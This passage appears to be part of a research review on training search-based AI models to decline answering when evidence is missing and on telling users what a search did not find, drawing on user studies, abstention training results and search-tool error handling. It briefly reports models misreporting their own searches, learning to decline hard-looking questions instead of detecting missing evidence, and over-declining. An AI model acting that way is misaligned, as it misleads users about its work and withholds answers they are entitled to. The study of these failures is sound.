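The "courage" factor, γ, controls how readily the model should attempt an answer. For a question with p = 0.3, an attempt earns 0.3 on average. Declining earns 0.7 if γ is 1, so the model should decline, but only 0.21 if γ is 0.2, so it should try. The reward also falls during training if the model declines more than expected. For a model first trained on example searches, the best setting raised accuracy on the questions it answered from 55.9% to 66.2%, but lowered accuracy across all questions from 55.2% to 52.9%.

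That caution may not carry over to other settings. Yang and colleagues tested the agent that Zhang's team had released, using the agent's own prompt format. It declined none of the questions whose evidence Yang's team had deleted. A difference in setup might explain this, but developers shouldn't assume that an agent trained to decline will still do so in a new product.

All these rewards depend on knowing which answers are right. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) notes that this kind of training has concentrated on tasks with something definite to check, such as a missing premise or a verifiable answer. Declining is harder to reward when experts would disagree about whether the evidence is enough.

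### A habit of declining or recognition of missing evidence

A model could earn these rewards by learning that certain kinds of question are hard and declining those, whatever the search returned. It would not need to detect that evidence is missing.

The results so far don't rule out that a model is declining questions because they look hard. The model Wei's team trained declined 84.5% of a set of difficult questions that almost no method answered correctly. It declined only 2.7% of the school mathematics problems, so it hadn't learned to decline everything. About 77% of the questions that Liu's 7-billion-parameter model declined were ones an ordinarily trained model also got wrong. But both comparisons are between different questions, and a model that declined whatever looked hard would do well on both.

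Running each question with and without its evidence, as suggested earlier for a company's search logs, would show whether a model recognises missing evidence or just tends to decline. A model that recognises missing evidence would decline much more often when the evidence is removed, while one that just tends to decline would do so about equally often both times.

Yang and colleagues ran this test on search agents. In training, they deleted the answers to some questions from the collections and rewarded the agent for declining those questions.

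| Agent | Declined, evidence deleted | Declined, evidence in the collection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, with a prompt that allows declining | 36.6% | 30.2% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, their training | 37.6% | 27.8% | 9.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, their training | 52.5% | 25.0% | 27.5 points |

For Qwen, the objection largely holds. The trained model declined nearly as often with the evidence in the collection as without it, while in models without this training the two rates differed by 5 to 10 points. Llama did learn to respond to missing evidence. Before training, it declined only 5.0% of the questions whose evidence had been deleted, so it can't have declined those more than 5 points more often than the others. But the Llama result comes from a single training run.

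The test also somewhat understates recognition. The agent may not have found the evidence that was in the collection, so it was right to decline in some of the middle-column cases.

Another result suggests that part of the learned caution depends on familiar wording. The researchers added eight copies of a false claim to the collection and looked at cases where the Qwen agent failed to find the true passage. The agent declined 30.6% of the time when the false claims came from the same model that wrote the training claims, and 15.2% when they came from a different model. The two sets also used different questions, which may explain some of the gap.

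Training on matched versions of a question looks more promising. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) trains a model on versions of each question that differ in their evidence: one with supporting passages, one with conflicting passages and one with no support. The trained model declined when retrieval had missed the answer, and was about as accurate on supported questions as a model trained only to answer. Control experiments indicated that the gain came from the matched versions, not from a general tendency to refuse.

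*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) makes a similar comparison with reasoning problems. Training on a problem with a missing premise made a model decline more unanswerable problems. When the researchers restored the one missing sentence to the training problem, the gain disappeared. The gain therefore depended on the missing information, not just on the subject or style of the example.

Matched training can still leave a model declining too often, because declining is easier to learn than answering from messy text. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) counters this by adding irrelevant passages to examples that contain enough evidence, so the model has to learn to answer despite them.

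*Regime Boundary Alignment* covers only cases where retrieval missed the answer, and leaves open whether a model can learn to judge partly relevant passages. The parental-leave page would make a good test, using a question about someone who joined on or after 1 July 2026. If the page includes the sentence limiting it to people who joined before that date, a model that recognises missing evidence should decline to give a figure. If that sentence is removed, the model should answer 16 weeks.

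## Telling users what the search did not find

A model that has learned to decline to answer can still fail to tell the user why it has no answer. If a user asks about a policy, "I don't know" could mean that no such policy exists, that the search software failed, or that the policy is in a folder the assistant can't read. The user's next step is different in each case.

### Seven ways to report a gap

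Designers have seven main options, and one reply can combine several of them.

| Design | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A plain statement that the search found nothing | Any search without useful results | Gives the user no next step |
| A partial answer that names the missing part | The search found some of the facts | Readers may stop at the part they got |
| The closest match, labelled as such | Near-miss passages and old documents | Readers may overlook the label |
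| Sentences marked as sourced or remembered | The model can answer partly from memory | The marks may be wrong |
| The collection and dates searched | Private collections with known limits | Takes space and some knowledge to interpret |
| A question back to the user | The question lacks a detail | Can't fill a gap in the documents |
| A handover to a person | The answer matters and somebody has it | Takes staff time |

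The next table shows four of them applied to the parental-leave question, for a search that returned only the page for people who joined before 1 July 2026.

| Design | Reply | What the employee can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | "I found no parental leave rule for people who joined after 1 July 2026." | The assistant doesn't have the answer. The rule may or may not exist. |
| Closest match | "I found no rule for people who joined after 1 July 2026. The closest page covers only people who joined before then, and gives them 16 weeks." | The 16 weeks are for other people. The company treats the two groups separately, so a rule for later joiners probably exists. |
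| Collection and dates | "I searched the HR policy folder, which was last updated on 30 November 2026, and found no rule for people who joined after 1 July. I can't search the legal team's files." | Searching the HR folder again is probably pointless. The legal team may have the rule. |
| Handover | "I found no rule for people who joined after 1 July 2026. Shall I send your question to the HR benefits team?" | Somebody who should know can answer, though the employee learns little about what the search covered. |

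One failed search is strong evidence that the documents lack the rule only if the search rarely misses an answer. A plain statement that the search found nothing reads the same however often it misses, so the employee needs to know something about the search's reliability to interpret it.

The closest match gives the most information about the policy, but 16 weeks is the only figure in the reply, and someone reading quickly may remember only that. Giving the restriction before the figure should make this less likely.

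Partial answers and clarifying questions suit other failures. If the search found only the first page of the new policy, a good partial answer would be "You get 20 weeks, but I couldn't find the page on how many of them are paid." Asking which country the employee works in would help if the company had a policy for each country, but not if the new policy were missing altogether.

### Users rarely notice the gap themselves

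Disclosure would matter less if readers could tell when an answer lacked support. In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) tested this with 96 online workers. They chose ten questions for which some of the top search results lacked the answer, and wrote correct and incorrect replies to each, with and without a source.

One question was where to combine mountain hiking with wineries famous for Malbec. The correct reply recommended Mendoza, in Argentina. The incorrect one recommended Penedès, in Spain, where wineries don't produce Malbec, and linked to a genuine page about wine tours there. The reply used this near miss as if it supported the claim.

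The researchers report that neither the errors nor the sources had a statistically significant effect on how workers rated the replies' correctness, their own confidence in the answers, or their satisfaction. They had made the errors easy to detect, so errors in real products may be harder to spot. A separate group of 27 workers did notice when replies to other questions covered only one side of an issue.

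People who know a subject notice more. In the Salesforce study *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), 21 people asked questions from their own fields and some on debated topics. Each used YouChat, Bing Copilot or Perplexity and compared the results with Google's while thinking aloud.

| Problem | Participants who raised it |
|---|---|
| Citations that didn't support the claim | 21 of 21 |
| Claims without a citation | 18 of 21 |
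| Overconfident language | 16 of 21 |
| More sources listed than used | 13 of 21 |

These figures show how many people raised each problem during a 90-minute session, not how often it occurred. Even these participants felt inclined to trust a confident answer. One said, "It writes so confidently, I feel convinced without even looking at the source."

### How people react to hedged answers

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" is the simplest warning. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. One group worked without AI. The others saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, half of them wrong, which were adapted from real Copilot replies.

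In two of the groups, half of the replies began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

| Result | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
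| Willingness to use the system, out of 5 | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by about nine percentage points. The gain from general hedges was smaller and not statistically significant. People without AI were the most accurate, but the assistant was wrong half the time, which is unusually often.

The next table shows how often people answered correctly, depending on whether the AI's reply was right.

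| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI reply | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Reply in the group without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, reply without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, reply with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| General group, reply without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| General group, reply with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Hedges helped more with wrong replies than they hurt with right ones, even though the researchers had placed them at random. Well-placed hedges should do better. With the general wording, hedging only the wrong replies would give about 71% accuracy on these figures, while hedging only the right ones would give 58%. (This assumes that people would react to each reply as they did in the experiment.)

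A wrong reply left people less accurate than no reply, even when it was hedged. An assistant that is probably wrong should therefore decline to answer rather than give a hedged guess, at least when users can look elsewhere. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) supports this. In its experiments, people could decline to answer, but those with AI advice did so less often, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate.

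The exact words matter too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different openings:

| Opening | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

In Kim's experiment, people still gave the same answer as the AI more than 70% of the time when its reply opened with a hedge. The full explanation and links that followed may have reassured them.

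A hedge also leaves the reader to guess why the assistant is unsure. Of the 186 people in the two hedged groups, 102 thought the system couldn't answer the question, for instance because it had found nothing or found conflicting sources. A few suspected it was trying to avoid liability or seem more human. "I found no page that covers this" would leave less room for such guesses.

### Explaining the limits

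More explanation isn't always better. In Łajewska, Spina and colleagues' *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024), 160 workers rated replies to ten questions. Most saw replies with a source, a confidence rating and, where relevant, a warning about a limitation, such as bias toward one viewpoint. The researchers made some of these explanations misleading, for example by giving a correct answer a low confidence rating.

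Workers rated replies with accurate explanations as slightly more useful than replies with misleading ones, but they gave the highest ratings to replies with no explanation. This doesn't prove that explanations are a bad idea. Explanations take time to read, and they may make people more critical of a reply, which could be the right reaction. Usefulness ratings did not differ significantly between text and graphic explanations.

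The workers could tell when the stated confidence seemed wrong, but not when a warning was irrelevant. An assistant could therefore add "this information may be out of date" to every reply without most people noticing that the warning was meaningless. A warning that names the missing fact is easier to check. When a search fails completely, the researchers recommend telling the user that the system found no answer instead of giving a response with a low confidence rating.

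Giving a reason makes an occasional refusal more acceptable. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each judged 18 replies. Some saw only correct and invented answers, while others also saw a few refusals or many. Some refusals included a reason, either too little relevant information or conflicting information.

People were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with invented ones, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the invented answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent.

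The World Bank's deployed assistant, AVA, searches more than 4,000 of the bank's reports. When they don't support an answer, it replies "I don't know", gives a short reason and suggests how to rephrase the question. Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues studied more than 2,200 AVA users in 116 countries over five months and interviewed 20 of them (*Learning from AVA*, 2026).

The interviews suggest that refusals helped people understand what AVA covered and when to trust it. Users can learn this more easily when an assistant searches a collection with a clear boundary, such as one institution's reports, than when it searches the whole web. The study didn't compare AVA with a version that lacked reasoned refusals, so it can't show how much difference they made.

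### When the assistant asks a question back

It is natural to ask a question when the user has left out a detail, but doing so can make the user less careful with the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks such as planning a trip or choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences.

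Everyone handled three tasks. In two of them, the assistant's reply broke a requirement stated in the task, for example by proposing to install a lock in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

| Result | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a reply | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |

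Acceptance rose almost as much for faulty replies as for correct ones. Some of the extra trust was reasonable, because replies given after questions fitted people's stated preferences. But those preferences were unrelated to the requirements that the faulty replies failed to meet.

People more often missed an error when it was in the part of the task the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of those replies compared with 43% of replies with an error elsewhere. For example, they were apparently less likely to check the installation date if the assistant had asked how they wanted a lock installed.

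The same could happen in the parental-leave case. The assistant might ask which country the employee works in, find that country's page for employees who joined earlier, and answer "16 weeks". The employee would see that the assistant had taken the country into account and might not think to check the joining date. The reply should therefore restate every condition that matters, including those the assistant didn't ask about.

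### What the display needs from the search tool

A display can explain a failure accurately only if the search tool reports what went wrong. A developer could turn the empty lists and error codes from Anthropic's web search tool into messages:

| What the tool returns | Message to the user |
|---|---|
| An empty list | "The search found no matches." |
| "unavailable" | "The search service isn't working. Please try again later." |
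| "too_many_requests" | "The search service is busy. Please try again shortly." |
| "max_uses_exceeded" | "I reached my search limit before finding an answer." |
| "query_too_long" | None yet, because the assistant can shorten the query and try again |

Failed searches count toward the limit, so an assistant can reach it without completing a single search. The message would be more useful if it gave the number of completed searches.

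Because models sometimes misreport their searches, the display should take facts about a search from the software's record rather than from the model's account. Anthropic's record of an ordinary search includes the query and each result's title, URL and date of last update. If the developer has limited the search to certain websites, the display can list those too.

With a similar record, the display could have shown "1 search, 18 results, 0 pages opened" for the PayPal question that Walters and colleagues tested. That would be a useful warning beside a confident answer.

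A search record can also mislead. In newer versions of Anthropic's search tool, the model can write code that filters the results before it reads them, so it may see only part of what the search returned. Another setting omits those results from the record the developer receives. A separate tool fetches whole pages, so a display that counts opened pages has to combine the records from both tools.

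The record also doesn't show whether a page supported the answer. For the near miss, "1 page opened" would be accurate but falsely reassuring. A display should therefore distinguish pages the search found, pages the model opened and pages the answer cites. This would also address the Salesforce participants' complaint about sources that were listed but not used.

To show which sentences come from the search and which come from the model's training, the software needs a grounding check that compares each sentence with the retrieved text. AVA requires a source for every factual claim and declines to answer when the evidence is insufficient or conflicting. If developers can set the check's threshold, a strict setting will mark some supported sentences as unsupported, and a lenient one will miss more unsupported sentences.

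Links alone are a poor substitute for a grounding check because many people don't follow them. Kim's participants clicked a link in about a third of replies, and Zheng's participants opened a source for 37% to 46% of replies. One of Kim's participants assumed an answer was right if the linked page's title agreed with it.

### Google's notices for poor results

Google introduced a notice for searches with poor matches in the United States in April 2020. According to *Getting to great matches in Google Search* (Tucker, 2020), the notice tells people that Google probably hasn't found what they are looking for and, where possible, suggests other searches and ways to reword the query.

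Search Engine Roundtable's *After Testing; Google Launches Search Tips* (2020) notes that during testing, people had to press a button to see the poor results. At launch, Google showed them below the notice. Showing the results gives people a chance to find something useful but makes the notice easier to ignore.

Google's later help page *Reliable results on Search* describes a broader notice, which reads "It looks like there aren't many great results for this search." It can appear when the results match the query poorly or when Google finds few signs that they are reliable. The notice would therefore suit a data void, where a page can match the query perfectly and still be false.

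Google took a different approach to its AI summaries in 2024, after they gave people some absurd advice. The web had little serious material on the question "How many rocks should I eat?", but a geological software company had republished a satirical article about it. The AI summary repeated the article's claim and linked to the company's site. Google's *AI Overviews* explains that these summaries show only information that top web results support. The rocks answer met that standard, so a grounding check wouldn't have caught it.

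Google then improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire and of posts by ordinary users, and restricted the overviews for questions where they had been less helpful. It also tightened the rules for health questions. It was already trying not to show overviews for hard news.

Google's 2020 notice warns people and leaves the results in place, while its 2024 limits remove the overview. Removing it prevents a bad answer, but someone who sees no overview can't tell whether Google found too little evidence or considered an overview unnecessary.

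### What warnings cost

People may stop reading a warning that they see often. In Kim's experiment, hedges still affected people's answers when they appeared on half the replies, but the session had only eight questions and lasted about 20 minutes, too short to show what happens after months of daily use. Nahar found that giving reasons for a refusal no longer raised satisfaction when refusals were frequent, which is another argument for showing warnings sparingly. Google expected its 2020 notice to appear only rarely.

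There is stronger evidence that warnings may drive users away, though it comes from what people reported in experiments, not from whether they left a real product. In Kim's study, first-person hedges lowered willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. General hedges didn't lower it, but they also improved accuracy less. Nahar's participants preferred invented answers to refusals, and even rare refusals with reasons slightly lowered their average satisfaction. Training an assistant on user ratings could therefore teach it to guess.

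AVA's five months of use show that a product can openly decline to answer and still keep users, but dissatisfied users may be missing from the results. Only 1,029 of the 2,259 people who registered are in the matched surveys from the beginning and end of the study. AVA's users were also professionals who needed sources they could cite, and people asking casual questions may be less patient with an assistant that declines.

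A company can report failed searches and limit the loss of user satisfaction by improving the search and giving any useful partial answer. For an HR assistant, some loss of satisfaction is worth accepting because a wrong figure for parental leave could harm an employee far more than a short delay would.

The experiments show little sign that warnings on some replies lead people to assume the others are safe and trust them too much. When the AI was wrong and gave no hedge, people in Kim's general group answered correctly 32.8% of the time, almost the same as the 33.0% in the group that never saw hedges. In the first-person group the figure was 43.6%, so seeing hedges on other replies may have made people more careful overall. Nahar's participants didn't rate answers from a system that sometimes refused as more accurate than answers from one that never did.

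But Kim's hedges appeared at random, so people had no reason to treat a missing hedge as a sign that the answer was reliable. They might start to do so after months with an assistant whose warnings are usually right. A company could reduce that risk by showing the search record under every reply, so that an employee who sees no warning can still check whether the assistant opened the leave policy.
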